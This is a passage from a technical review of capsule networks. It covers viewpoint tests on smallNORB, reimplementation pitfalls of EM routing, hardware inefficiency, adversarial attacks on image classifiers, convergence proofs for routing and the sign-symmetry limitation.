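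The results on other datasets were less striking. On NORB, a harder version of smallNORB with shifted toys and added backgrounds, the network had 2.6% error against a record of 2.7%. On MNIST it had 0.44% error, compared with 0.25% for CapsNet. On CIFAR-10, with a wider first layer, it had 11.9% error, compared with 10.6% for seven CapsNets together.

### Unfamiliar viewpoints

The standard smallNORB test uses new toys but familiar camera angles. To test new angles, Hinton and colleagues trained both networks on the six compass directions from 300 to 40 degrees, which make up a third of the training data, and tested them on the twelve directions from 60 to 280 degrees. In a second experiment, they trained on the three lowest elevations and tested on the six higher ones.

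As in the affNIST experiment, the researchers first matched the two networks. They stopped training the capsule network when its error on the test toys, seen from familiar angles, equaled that of the convolutional network, and then compared the two on the rest of the test set:

| Test images | Convolutional network | Capsule network |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar directions | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| New directions | 20% | 13.5% |
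| Familiar elevations | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| New elevations | 17.8% | 12.3% |

The capsule network makes about a third fewer mistakes in both experiments. This supports the geometric argument better than the affNIST result does, because turning a toy in depth changes its image more than stretching or tilting changes a digit's. But the capsule network's error more than triples when the viewing direction is new. Perfect poses might not prevent this, since a toy seen from behind shows parts that never appeared in training.

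The experiment compares whole networks, and Hinton and colleagues report a one-pass result only for familiar viewpoints. The advantage on new viewpoints could therefore come from routing, matrix poses, the sharing of transformation matrices across positions, or the loss.

### Reproducing the result

Hinton and colleagues did not release their code, so other programmers had to rebuild the network from the paper. In *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing"*, Gritzman (2019) examined several public versions while writing a new one at IBM Research and identified three pitfalls.

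In the most common error, many programmers made a child's couplings add up to 1 separately at each position, instead of over all the parents that receive its vote. This removed the competition between parents at different positions. A child near the middle of the grid votes for parents at nine positions, so its couplings add up to 9, and the rule that a part has a single parent no longer holds.

A second problem is that when only one child remains assigned to a parent, the variance is zero and the calculation fails. Gritzman never saw this with one or two passes in the smaller version of the network, but saw it consistently with three or more, as the couplings approached 0 or 1. Adding 0.0001 to every variance prevents the failure.

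The remaining pitfall is that the activation formula multiplies a parent's cost by the total weight of its children, which varies widely between layers. In the smaller network, this total averages 80 for a class capsule, but only 2.6 and 2.0 for parents in the two convolutional capsule layers. A value of λ that suits one layer can push all the activations in another to 0 or 1, or keep them all near the middle, and learning may never start. To prevent this, Gritzman divided each layer's totals by that layer's average.

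The corrected code beat the other public versions, the best of which had reached 91.8% accuracy, but it did not match the original:

| Version | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues, full-size network | 90.3% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Gritzman, smaller network | 86.2% | 95.4% | 93.7% |
| "yl-1993", a public version in PyTorch | 74.8% | 89.5% | 82.5% |

The fairest comparison for Gritzman's 95.4% accuracy is the 97.8% that Hinton and colleagues reported for their own smaller network. Gritzman's error is about twice as high, and only slightly below the 5.2% error of the 2018 convolutional baseline. The reimplementation therefore did not confirm that the capsule network beats the record. In all three versions a second pass helped a great deal, but a third pass helped only in the original.

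Parents with only one child might explain why extra passes can hurt. With a single vote, such a parent has a tiny spread and looks like an excellent cluster. Gritzman's correction keeps the arithmetic from failing, but the parent can still become active because of that one vote. Neither Gritzman nor Hinton and colleagues tested this explanation.

In Gritzman's settings, λ also rises with each pass, from 0.0005 in the first to 0.00098 in the second and 0.00143 in the third, so changing the number of passes changes the final λ. For a parent to reach an activation of 0.95, the saving from switching it on has to be about 5,900 units at the first value but about 2,100 at the third. A cleaner experiment would hold the final λ fixed while varying the number of passes.

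### Why convolutional capsules ran slowly

Hinton and colleagues ended their 2018 paper with a plan to write an efficient version and test much larger models on datasets such as ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) explain why this was hard, having run into the difficulty in their own capsule research. According to a summary by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, Barham and Isard's convolutional capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the weights of their convolutional network. Yet it ran much more slowly in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main machine learning frameworks, and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

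Convolutional capsules run reasonably well on ordinary processors but poorly on graphics processors and Google's TPUs, the accelerator chips on which researchers train almost all neural networks. Arranging instructions to keep such a chip busy is difficult even for an ordinary convolution, and capsules add several more dimensions to arrange. Engineers therefore tune a small number of routines by hand, and anything outside that set runs badly.

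EM routing needs much more memory than an ordinary convolution because it has to keep every vote for the next pass, while a convolution adds up its products as it goes and stores only the totals. For one small image, the first convolutional capsule layer of the 2018 network has 331,776 votes, which come to about 5.3 million numbers. A convolution with the same output would store 18,432. At four bytes per number, the capsule layer's votes take about 1.4 gigabytes for a batch of 64 images.

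Barham and Isard tried compilers that generate routines automatically. The compilers could handle only small fragments of a program, and even on an ordinary convolution the result fell short by a factor of eight after an hour's search. For the capsule layer, one compiler beat hand-written code after about 17 minutes, but a complete network contains many such routines, and the best arrangement of data for one may not suit the next. The easiest and fastest solution was to build the layer from operations the frameworks already had, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than the calculation requires.

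Barham and Isard see this as part of a wider problem: engineers keep speeding up five-year-old benchmarks, which makes new ideas harder to try. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues add that the voting is inefficient as well as the routing, so a more efficient routing procedure solves only part of the problem. Slow software helps explain why the evidence for EM routing comes mostly from small images. Faster software may not have been enough to make capsules work well on large ones, though, because the disappointing results on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels, suggest that speed was not the only obstacle.

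### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate which changes will most increase its error. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the weights, and may prepare the images on a different network in the hope that they fool this one too.

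Capsules might resist such attacks because many votes have to agree before a parent becomes active, which is also why they are supposed to resist clutter. Hinton and colleagues tested this on smallNORB with two simple white-box attacks. Both were much less effective against the capsule network than against the convolutional one. Under the simpler attack, the capsule network's accuracy never fell below 20%, the level of random guessing among five classes, while the convolutional network's fell well below it. But the capsule network did not do noticeably better on adversarial images prepared with another convolutional network.

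This combination raises the suspicion that the white-box attacks missed damaging changes that do exist. These attacks follow the network's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the loss, so they can fail when the gradients are a poor guide. Hinton and colleagues checked for one version of this problem, numerical instability. They found that the capsule network's gradients had fewer zeros than the convolutional network's and were about 100 times smaller. In an earlier case where numerical instability had produced apparent robustness, the factor was 10<sup>16</sup>. A numerical failure is therefore unlikely, but gradients of a reasonable size can still point in directions that don't help the attack.

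Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, tried four stronger attacks on capsule networks with dynamic routing. They used MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing). For each dataset they trained a capsule network and a convolutional network to nearly the same accuracy, then measured how large a change each attack needed. Each number in the table is the change needed for the capsule network divided by the change needed for the convolutional network, so a number above 1 means the capsule network was harder to fool.

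| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (aims for one chosen wrong class) | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Boundary (black-box) | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| DeepFool (accepts any wrong class) | 1.89 | 1.77 | 1.95 | 0.70 |
| Universal (one change for many images) | 1.71 | 2.03 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

Michels and colleagues conclude that sufficiently sophisticated attacks fool capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones, but their results are more mixed. The capsule network was harder to fool in nine of sixteen comparisons, including all four on MNIST, but easier to fool in three of the four on CIFAR-10.

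The DeepFool row probably overstates the capsule networks' robustness. DeepFool can settle for any wrong class, while the Carlini–Wagner attack has to reach a chosen one, so DeepFool should need smaller changes. It did against the convolutional networks on all four datasets, but against the capsule networks it needed larger changes on three of the four, for example 0.80 versus 0.60 on SVHN. DeepFool apparently missed smaller changes that would have worked, as one would expect if the capsule networks' gradients were misleading.

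Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) reached a similar diagnosis in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*. They compared ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, with a version that feeds the same convolutional features into a capsule layer with dynamic routing. The two were about equally accurate on unaltered images. They attacked both networks with a strong standard method, then attacked the capsule network with a method designed for capsules. They repeated the tests after adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. The table gives the accuracy under attack, averaged over five runs.

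| Dataset and training | ResNet-18, standard attack | Capsules, standard attack | Capsules, capsule-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | 17.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 43.9% | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 0.1% | 34.8% | 8.1% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 36.1% | 33.4% | 30.4% |

With ordinary training, the capsule network's advantage mostly disappears under an attack designed for capsule networks. With adversarial training, it matches ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but trails it on SVHN. Adding the capsule-specific attack to the training raised its SVHN accuracy to 34.9%, still slightly below ResNet-18's. Gu, Wu and Tresp conjecture that the routing passes obscure the gradients that standard attacks rely on. They decline to call capsule networks more robust even where some advantage remains, because the capsule network has more weights and a better attack might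 remove that advantage.

They also found that on attacked images, most votes for the correct class were nearly perpendicular to that class's output and so contributed almost nothing. Votes for the strongest wrong class became longer and received larger coupling coefficients. The argument from coincidence assumes that unrelated votes rarely match by accident, but an attacker can make them match deliberately, and routing then amplifies the match.

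These later studies attacked networks that use dynamic routing, so they do not directly refute the 2018 result for EM routing. Gu, Wu and Tresp note that their attack would need adapting to a network that stores activations separately from poses. Gu, Tresp and Hu left adversarial examples out of their general 2021 comparison of capsule and convolutional networks because they thought the race between attacks and defenses made a solid conclusion difficult. RobCaps, a 2023 study, found capsule networks more robust than comparable convolutional ones, but found that dynamic routing contributed little to the difference.

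### Detecting attacks by reconstruction

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, accepted that capsule networks were as vulnerable to black-box attacks as convolutional ones, and proposed using CapsNet's decoder to detect the attacks. The decoder reconstructs the image from the winning class capsule. If the network classifies an altered 6 as a 1, the decoder draws something like a 1, which does not match the input. The researchers flag any image that differs too much from its reconstruction, pixel by pixel. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of unaltered images.

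An ordinary convolutional network can use the same alarm if it has a decoder. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) compares CapsNet with two such networks of the same size. One divides its last hidden layer into a group of units for each class and reconstructs the image from the winning group, as CapsNet does. The other reconstructs the image from the whole layer. The paper measures the undetected rate, which is the share of attempts that fool the network without triggering the alarm.

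On MNIST, all three networks caught every successful attack of the simpler white-box kinds. The Carlini–Wagner attack, aimed at a chosen wrong class, got past CapsNet in 2% of attempts, past the class-by-class convolutional network in 8%, and past the other in 47%. Qin and colleagues then devised an attack that tries to evade the alarm as well as fool the network. It gave these undetected rates when aimed at a chosen class:

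| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 33.7% | 29.8% | 79.2% |
| Convolutional, reconstruction from winning class | 68.1% | 84.4% | 97.9% |
| Convolutional, reconstruction from whole layer | 71.2% | 88.4% | 99.3% |

CapsNet does best on every dataset, but it offers little protection on SVHN, where 97.5% of attacks that aimed for any wrong class succeeded undetected. The comparison also doesn't establish what role routing plays, because Qin and colleagues did not test a one-pass CapsNet.

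Qin and colleagues argue that the undetected rate is unfair to CapsNet, because the attack had made many of the undetected images look like the class CapsNet assigned them to. A house number altered to pass for a 0 often did resemble a 0, so classifying it as a 0 is arguably right. Attacks on CapsNet also succeeded more often between similar classes, such as shirts and T-shirts, while success against the convolutional networks depended less on resemblance. They take this as a sign that CapsNet relies on features closer to those people use. They chose the sample images at random, which helps, but they based the comparison with human vision on their own inspection of the images rather than asking people to label them.

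In their test on naturally corrupted digits, however, CapsNet misread 83.7% of MNIST digits with simulated fog, against about 66% for both convolutional networks, and 70.6% with simulated frost, against 36% to 38%. People read such digits easily. CapsNet's alarm did catch essentially all of these errors, giving better warning than the convolutional networks did. The difference was large on low-contrast digits, where CapsNet's alarm missed none of its errors, while the convolutional networks misread and failed to flag a third to a half of the images.

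CapsNet's advantage in detection shrank when Gu, Wu and Tresp combined the evasive attack with their capsule-specific one. On Fashion-MNIST, with any wrong class allowed, its undetected rate rose from 78.2% to 86.1%. The class-by-class convolutional network had a rate of 81.2% under the evasive attack alone.

The method also depends on simple images. Qin and colleagues extended it to CIFAR-10 with a deeper decoder, and CapsNet's detection worked better there when the decoder received only the winning capsule than when it received all of them. But they warn that two photographs can show the same thing and still differ greatly pixel by pixel. If a photograph has a background, the decoder would have to reconstruct the whole scene from a description of one object.

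## 2018 to 2025: what the iterations optimize and where they end

When Hinton and colleagues replaced dynamic routing in 2018, they wrote that its squashing step "prevents the existence of any sensible objective function" for the passes to minimize. An objective would be useful because, if every pass lowers one known quantity, the passes cannot cycle, and the minimum of that quantity shows where they would end if they kept running. Researchers found a partial objective within months and a complete one in 2025, which has its minima where every child gives its whole vote to a single parent.

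### A clustering loss that changes with every pass

Wang and Liu (2018), in *An Optimization View on Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, separated a parent's output $v_j$ into its length $w_j$ and its direction $d_j$, a vector of length 1. They considered the loss

$$L = -\sum_{i,j} w_j\,c_{ij}\,(\hat u_{j|i}\cdot d_j) + \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\ln\frac{c_{ij}}{c_{ij}^{\text{old}}}$$

The first sum is a clustering loss, which is low when each child gives most weight to the parents whose direction matches its votes. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the couplings have moved from those of the previous pass.

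If the couplings stay fixed, the best direction for each parent is that of its weighted sum of votes, as in dynamic routing. If the directions stay fixed, the best couplings are proportional to $c_{ij}^{\text{old}}\exp(w_j\,\hat u_{j|i}\cdot d_j)$. Since $w_j d_j = v_j$, this is the same as adding the agreement to the logit. The loss therefore explains how routing updates the directions and couplings, but not how it sets the length $w_j$. Minimizing $L$ over $w_j$ would make every output as long as possible, whereas squashing makes each output's length depend on its weighted sum of votes. Wang and Liu acknowledge this gap. The old couplings in the KL term also change on every pass, so each pass lowers a different function.

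Wang and Liu's own procedure avoids both problems. It leaves $w_j$ out of the loss and sets the lengths only after the last pass. It also replaces the KL term with $\alpha\sum c_{ij}\ln c_{ij}$, which pulls the couplings towards equality instead of towards their previous values. Each logit is then the current agreement divided by $\alpha$, recomputed on each pass instead of accumulated. Gradually lowering $\alpha$ makes the couplings more unequal. Wang and Liu also divide each vote by the size of its transformation matrix, so that large weights cannot inflate the agreement.

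The test used images of three simple shapes in random positions. A capsule network had to group the pixels by shape without labels. The score is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one.

| Passes | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 0.647 | 0.830 | 0.862 | 0.879 |
| Wang and Liu's routing | 0.816 | 0.901 | 0.911 | 0.914 |

The new version leads throughout, by most at three passes. This is one small task, and the paper gives no variation between runs.

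### The function that dynamic routing descends

Ye, Li and Shen (2025), in *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules*, found a single objective for the original procedure, squashing included. The derivative of $z - \arctan z$ is $z^2/(1+z^2)$, which is exactly the length that squashing gives to a total of length $z$. Define

$$R(C) = \sum_j \big(\|s_j\| - \arctan\|s_j\|\big), \qquad s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}$$

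Differentiating with respect to one coupling gives

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial c_{ij}} = \hat u_{j|i}\cdot v_j$$

The agreement is therefore the slope of $R$, and adding it to the logit is a step toward higher $R$. Ye and colleagues state the result for $-R$, which the procedure descends. The linear constraints are that couplings cannot be negative and that each child's couplings add up to 1.

They prove that $-R$ falls on every pass. Their proof uses the theory of convex conjugates, but a shorter argument gives the same bound. Write $c_{ij}$ for the old couplings, $c'_{ij}$ for the new ones and $a_{ij}$ for the agreements. The update means that

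$$\ln c'_{ij} - \ln c_{ij} = a_{ij} - k_i$$

where $k_i$ is whatever constant makes child $i$'s couplings add up to 1. Multiply both sides by $c'_{ij}-c_{ij}$ and add up over all pairs. The constants disappear, because each child's changes add up to zero:

$$\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}(c'_{ij}-c_{ij}) = \sum_{i,j}(c'_{ij}-c_{ij})(\ln c'_{ij}-\ln c_{ij}) \;\ge\; \sum_{i,j}(c'_{ij}-c_{ij})^2$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm has a slope of at least 1 between 0 and 1. Finally, $R$ is convex, meaning that it curves upward, so it never falls below its tangent. The actual gain in $R$ is therefore at least the sum on the left:

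$$R(C') - R(C) \ge \sum_{i,j}(c'_{ij}-c_{ij})^2$$

So this part of the theorem is correct, and it holds for any set of votes. The passes cannot cycle.

Ye and colleagues' proof that the couplings themselves also converge has a gap. $R$ has an upper limit, so its gains must shrink to zero, and so must the changes in the couplings. But a sequence whose changes shrink to zero need not converge. For example, $\sin(\ln t)$ keeps swinging between −1 and 1 as $t$ grows, even though its changes from step to step shrink to zero and their squares have a finite sum. The couplings may well converge, but proving it takes a further argument.

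### Why each child ends with one parent

$R$ curves upward, so $-R$ is concave and has its minima at the corners of the permitted region. For a child with two possible parents, the permitted couplings form a line segment. With three they form a triangle, and in general they form a simplex with one corner for each parent. At a given parent's corner, the child is coupled only to that parent.

If a child divides its vote between A and B, shifting weight towards either parent traces a straight line, and $R$ is higher at one end of that line than in the middle. So no division can be even a local maximum of $R$ unless the child's votes for both parents are zero. CapsNet has 1,152 children and ten parents, so there are 10<sup>1152</sup> corners, where every child gives all its weight to one parent, and the passes aren't guaranteed to find the best one.

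The earlier example with three children and two parents shows the climb. Children 1 and 2 agree about parent A, and child 3's vote fits parent B better.

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 5 | Pass 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling of child 1 to A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Coupling of child 3 to A | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00001 |
| $R$ | 1.30 | 2.38 | 3.04 | 3.51 | 3.57 |

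The passes reach the highest corner, where $R = 3.57$. The corner where all three children route to A is a lower peak, with $R = 3.12$. Passes that started near that peak would stay there, because shifting child 3 towards B would lower $R$ before raising it.

Paik and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2019 without an objective. With $c'_{ij}$ again standing for the new coupling, their form of the update is

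$$c'_{ij} = c_{ij}\cdot\frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k c_{ik}\,e^{a_{ik}}}$$

They asked when it leaves the couplings unchanged. For every pair, either $c_{ij}=0$ or the fraction equals 1:

$$e^{a_{ij}} = \sum_k c_{ik}\,e^{a_{ik}}$$

The right-hand side is the same for all of a child's parents, so every parent that keeps a share must have exactly the same agreement with the child. This is automatic when only one parent keeps a share. When two do, their agreement must tie, and the tie is unstable because a parent with a slight lead gets more of the vote, which pulls its output closer to the vote and increases the lead.

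Paik and colleagues call this tendency polarization. In their histograms of coupling coefficients after ten passes, most values are near 0 and a few are near 1. They never saw the couplings diverge or oscillate, which is consistent with the 2025 proof. Ye and colleagues also saw polarization. In a test with random two-dimensional votes and 20 passes, three of four parents ended with outputs of nearly full length, while the fourth parent's output shrank to zero.

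Ties are less unusual than Paik and colleagues suggest, though. If a child capsule's output is zero, its votes are all zero vectors, so it agrees equally with every parent and its couplings stay equal however many iterations are run. Capsules that die during training can end up in this state.

They say Wang and Liu's routing has the same problem, but their derivation does not extend to it either, because that routing does not accumulate logits. If $\alpha = 1$ and no child's output is longer than 1, agreements stay between −1 and 1, and with ten parents no coupling can exceed 0.45. The polarization that Paik and colleagues observed with this setting would require longer child outputs.

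Polarization may not be a fault. Every part in a parse tree has exactly one parent, so a polarized layer has the form the theory requires. Paik and colleagues object that polarization makes the network overconfident, leaving it unable to express uncertainty about which whole a part belongs to.

### A Gaussian that shrinks onto one vote

EM routing recomputes its couplings on each pass instead of accumulating them, so the same derivation does not apply. Its couplings polarize for a different reason. If one child's vote lies very close to a parent's mean and the parent's spread is already small, that vote has a much higher density than the others. The child's coupling rises, the mean moves closer to its vote, and the spread shrinks again. Halving the spread in all 16 pose numbers multiplies the density at the mean by 65,536. In the limit, the Gaussian becomes an infinitely narrow spike on one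 vote.

Statisticians call this the singularity problem of Gaussian mixtures. Paik and colleagues argue that it is worse than usual in capsule networks because each Gaussian has so few points. They count nine children per parent in a layer with 3 × 3 kernels. The ratio is lower still in the 2018 network, because the first convolutional capsule layer has a stride of 2. That layer has 6,272 children for 1,152 parents, or 5.4 per parent, and the next layer has 2.25 per parent.

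Like Gritzman, Paik and colleagues added a constant to every variance. They found that a large constant stabilized training, but accuracy then only approached that of uniform routing. A large enough constant makes each Gaussian so wide that it gives nearly the same density to every vote, so the constant stabilizes training partly by weakening the routing.

### The plot that seemed to show convergence

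Sabour and colleagues plotted logit changes for MNIST that shrank from 0.007 in the second pass to about 0.00001 in the fifth. This appears to contradict the findings above, because polarized logits should keep growing. In the three-child example, child 1's logit for A rises by about 1.9 on every pass, however long routing runs.

In *Capsule Networks with Max-Min Normalization* (2019), Zhao, Kleinhans and colleagues complained that the couplings were too uniform to separate one class's features from another's, the opposite of Paik and colleagues' complaint that year. In a CapsNet that Zhao's group had trained on MNIST, most logits stayed at zero and most couplings at 0.1 through all the passes, and only a few moved much.

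The number of children may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose all 1,152 children in CapsNet contribute equally to the correct class, whose total has length 3 while the couplings are still 0.1. Each vote then needs to contribute only 3/115.2 ≈ 0.026 in the direction of the output, and its agreement is 0.026 × 0.9 ≈ 0.023. Paik and colleagues instead attached a capsule layer to a deep convolutional network and averaged its last feature map over all positions. That leaves 512 numbers, enough for 32 capsules of 16. With 32 children, the same total requires 0.94 from each vote, and the agreement is 0.84. If the children agree with no other class, their coupling to the correct class grows as follows:

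| Children | Pass 1 | Pass 3 | Pass 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.998 |

The larger layer moves toward the same corner, but would need about 260 passes to bring the coupling to 0.99. Real votes are unequal, so some children would polarize much sooner, like the few that Zhao and colleagues saw move. Averaged over all ten parents, the logits in this calculation change by about 0.002 per pass, the same order of magnitude as the 0.007 in the 2017 plot, and a small change at that stage means that routing has hardly begun.

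The figure of 0.00001 is too small to be the average size of the logit changes that the printed procedure makes in a well-trained network. When the correct capsule's output has length 0.9, its total has length 3, and the agreements weighted by their couplings add up to 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. No coupling exceeds 1, so the sizes of the 11,520 logit changes must add up to at least 2.7. Their average is therefore at least 0.0002, more than twenty times the reported value. Increases and decreases may have cancelled, or the program may have measured something slightly different. In either case, the plot is not evidence that routing settles within five passes.

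### Stopping at three passes

Gu and Tresp write a coupling after $t$ passes as a softmax of the accumulated agreements:

$$c_{ij}^{(t+1)} \propto \exp\big(\hat u_{j|i}\cdot(v_j^{(1)}+v_j^{(2)}+\dots+v_j^{(t)})\big)$$

Once a parent's output has nearly stopped changing, the sum of its outputs over $t$ passes is about $t$ times that output. More passes then sharpen the softmax, just as multiplying every agreement by a larger number would.

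苏剑林 (2018), in *Uncovering the Mist*, drew this conclusion months after the procedure appeared. With unlimited passes the softmax becomes winner-take-all. 苏剑林 considers this unreasonable because different categories share features, as cats and dogs have similar eyes. Categories do share features, but within one picture a given eye belongs to one animal. 苏剑林's stronger objection is that a theory of routing should not depend on an arbitrary number of passes that must not be too large. 苏剑林 suggests replacing the logit with the latest agreement, as Wang and Liu also do, instead of adding the agreement to it, and reports that this gave the same results in open-source capsule code.

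Classifiers tend to become less accurate when routing runs longer. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell with more passes on all five datasets, and Paik and colleagues got their best routing results with two or three passes. The 2018 network's error on smallNORB more than doubled between three passes and five. On Wang and Liu's grouping task, however, both procedures were still improving at 15 passes. Decisive assignments help when grouping pixels, so the best number of passes seems to depend on the task.

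Hard assignments may not cause the harm by themselves. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version in which each child's whole vote goes to one parent after the first pass. It reached 99.24% accuracy on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.36 points across runs, against 99.28% for the usual softmax. But MNIST is an easy test of this, since nearly every stroke in an image belongs to the same digit.

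Their preferred remedy rescales each child's logits so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Accuracy then rose with more passes. With three passes, it improved from 73.65% to 75.92% on CIFAR-10, and from 89.08% to 93.09% on digits with added backgrounds. But these couplings no longer add up to 1, so a child can fully support several parents, which breaks the rule that a part belongs to one whole.

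Researchers choose three passes for the test results, as they would choose a learning rate, and training adapts the transformation matrices to that setting. Ten passes would not give a more accurate version of the same answer. Hinton and colleagues' remark about a "sensible" objective partly holds, since an objective exists, but the network often classifies best when the passes stop well short of the objective's minimum.

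### An input and its negative

In *Limitation of Capsule Networks*, Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021) proved that if every child's pose changes sign, no parent's activation changes under either dynamic routing or EM routing, no matter how many passes routing runs.

For dynamic routing, replace every child's output $u_i$ with $-u_i$. The votes change sign, because $W_{ij}(-u_i) = -\hat u_{j|i}$. The first couplings do not depend on the votes, so each total becomes $-s_j$. Squashing depends only on length and keeps direction, so the output becomes $-v_j$. The agreement is then

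$$(-\hat u_{j|i})\cdot(-v_j) = \hat u_{j|i}\cdot v_j$$

which is what it was before. The logits and the next couplings are therefore also unchanged, and the same reasoning covers every later pass. The final outputs are $-v_j$, with the same lengths.

In EM routing, if the children's pose matrices change sign and their activations stay the same, the votes become $-V_{ij}$ and the means become $-\mu_j$. Each squared distance $(V_{ij}-\mu_j)^2$ is unchanged, and so are the spreads, costs, activations, densities and couplings that follow from these distances. Again, the parents' poses change sign while their activations stay the same.

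When all its inputs change sign, a second capsule layer also flips the signs of its output poses and leaves its activations unchanged, so the symmetry passes through any number of layers. Because the final classification depends only on activations, a stack of such layers always puts an input and its negative in the same class. It is therefore not a universal approximator, a network that can approximate any reasonable function if it is large enough. The 2018 network partly avoids this limitation because coordinate addition adds a fixed position, which does not change sign, to each vote in the last layer.

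Peer and colleagues argue that the first capsule layer is safe in practice. They describe primary capsules as the output of a convolution with ReLU, which contains no negative numbers, so a nonzero vector and its negative can never both occur. This description fits some implementations, including that of Zhao and colleagues, but not the original designs as published. Sabour and colleagues apply squashing rather than ReLU to the primary capsules, and squashing keeps negative numbers negative. The 2018 primary poses are linear combinations of ReLU outputs, so they can also be negative. Even so, two natural images are unlikely to produce exactly opposite outputs in every capsule.

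The remedy is a bias, a learned constant of the kind that most neural networks already have. In dynamic routing, Peer and colleagues add it to each parent's total:

$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i} + \text{bias}_j$$

The totals for an input and its negative then differ in length. The 2017 paper does not mention a bias, but Peer and colleagues say theirs follows the paper's original implementation, so the limit may not have affected the published CapsNet results.

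For EM routing they add the bias to the votes, giving $V_{ij} = M_iW_{ij} + \text{bias}_j$. As printed, this does not quite work, because every vote for a parent moves by the same amount. That shifts the mean but not the spread, so an input and its negative still produce the same activations in that layer. Their poses differ in more than sign, so the next capsule layer can produce different activations for them. A separate bias for each child would fix the problem within one layer.

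To test the theorem, Peer and colleagues trained 1,200 networks to tell whether a number between −1 and 1 is negative. The networks had one to four capsule layers, with 10 to 30 capsules per layer and 10 to 18 numbers per capsule. Half had a bias. None of the networks without a bias did better than chance, even on their training data, while those with a bias reached high accuracy.

They also trained deeper networks on ordinary images, with three runs for each setting. The table gives average test accuracy at the depths around which training fails:

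| Routing and dataset | Layers | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, MNIST | 4 | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic, MNIST | 5 | 9.8% | 99.3% |
| Dynamic, smallNORB | 4 | 88.2% | 88.8% |
| Dynamic, smallNORB | 5 | 20.0% | 87.1% |
| EM, MNIST | 9 | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| EM, MNIST | 11 | 10.7% | 99.0% |
| EM, smallNORB | 7 | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| EM, smallNORB | 9 | 20.8% | 87.0% |

A bias clearly helps deep capsule networks train, and it adds only 0.07% more parameters in a five-layer network. It is less clear that it helps by breaking the symmetry. Without a bias, squashing shrinks a total of length 0.1 to an output of length 0.01, so a few such layers can reduce a signal to almost nothing. A bias keeps the totals away from zero, which could make training work even if opposite inputs never occurred. The sudden fall to exactly chance level, with no variation between runs, suggests a vanished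 signal more than confusion between inputs and their negatives.

The extra layers did not improve the results either. With dynamic routing and a bias, accuracy on smallNORB fell from 91.0% with two layers to 82.5% with six.

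## 2018 to 2020: whether routing makes a network equivariant

Peer and colleagues' proof concerns a change of sign, which no camera movement produces. Capsules were meant to handle shifts, rotations and new viewpoints by letting the pose change with the viewpoint while the activation stays constant. For a trained network to behave this way, its primary capsules must represent true poses, so that a new viewpoint multiplies every pose by the same matrix. The votes must then change by that matrix too. Routing must also pass the change on to the parent's pose without altering the parent's activation.

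Both founding designs compute the poses of primary capsules from ordinary convolutional features, which are not equivariant to rotation, so neither ensures that the capsules hold true poses. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) found that even the activations of primary capsules change under affine transformations. If the poses are correct, though, algebra can show what the votes and the routing each contribute.

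### What the votes contribute

Let a new viewpoint turn every child's pose $M_i$ into $TM_i$. In a matrix capsule layer, as in the mouth-and-nose example, each vote $V_{ij} = M_iW_{ij}$ then becomes $TM_iW_{ij} = TV_{ij}$, whatever the learned matrix. The parent's pose is a weighted mean of the votes, and if the weights $r_{ij}$ do not change, it becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i r_{ij}\,TV_{ij}}{\sum_i r_{ij}} = T\mu_j$$

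Hinton and colleagues say that as the viewpoint changes, "any agreement between votes from different parts will persist", but they do not separate the contribution of the votes from that of the routing. The equation above does, and it requires only that the weights stay the same. Uniform routing meets this condition as long as the children's activations are constant. A matrix capsule layer with no routing is therefore already equivariant in its poses, and adding routing can only preserve or break that property.

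Routing could still help when the poses are imperfect. If a few children's poses change incorrectly with the viewpoint, their votes will differ from the others, and giving those votes less weight makes the parent's pose more accurate.

### How EM routing can break equivariance

EM routing measures the spread of the votes separately for each pose number, so the result depends on the direction of the axes. The following case is not in the 2018 paper. Take only the two numbers that give a parent's position, and suppose the votes have variance 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically, with no correlation. The activation depends on the sum of the logarithms of the spreads:

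$$\ln 1 + \ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$$

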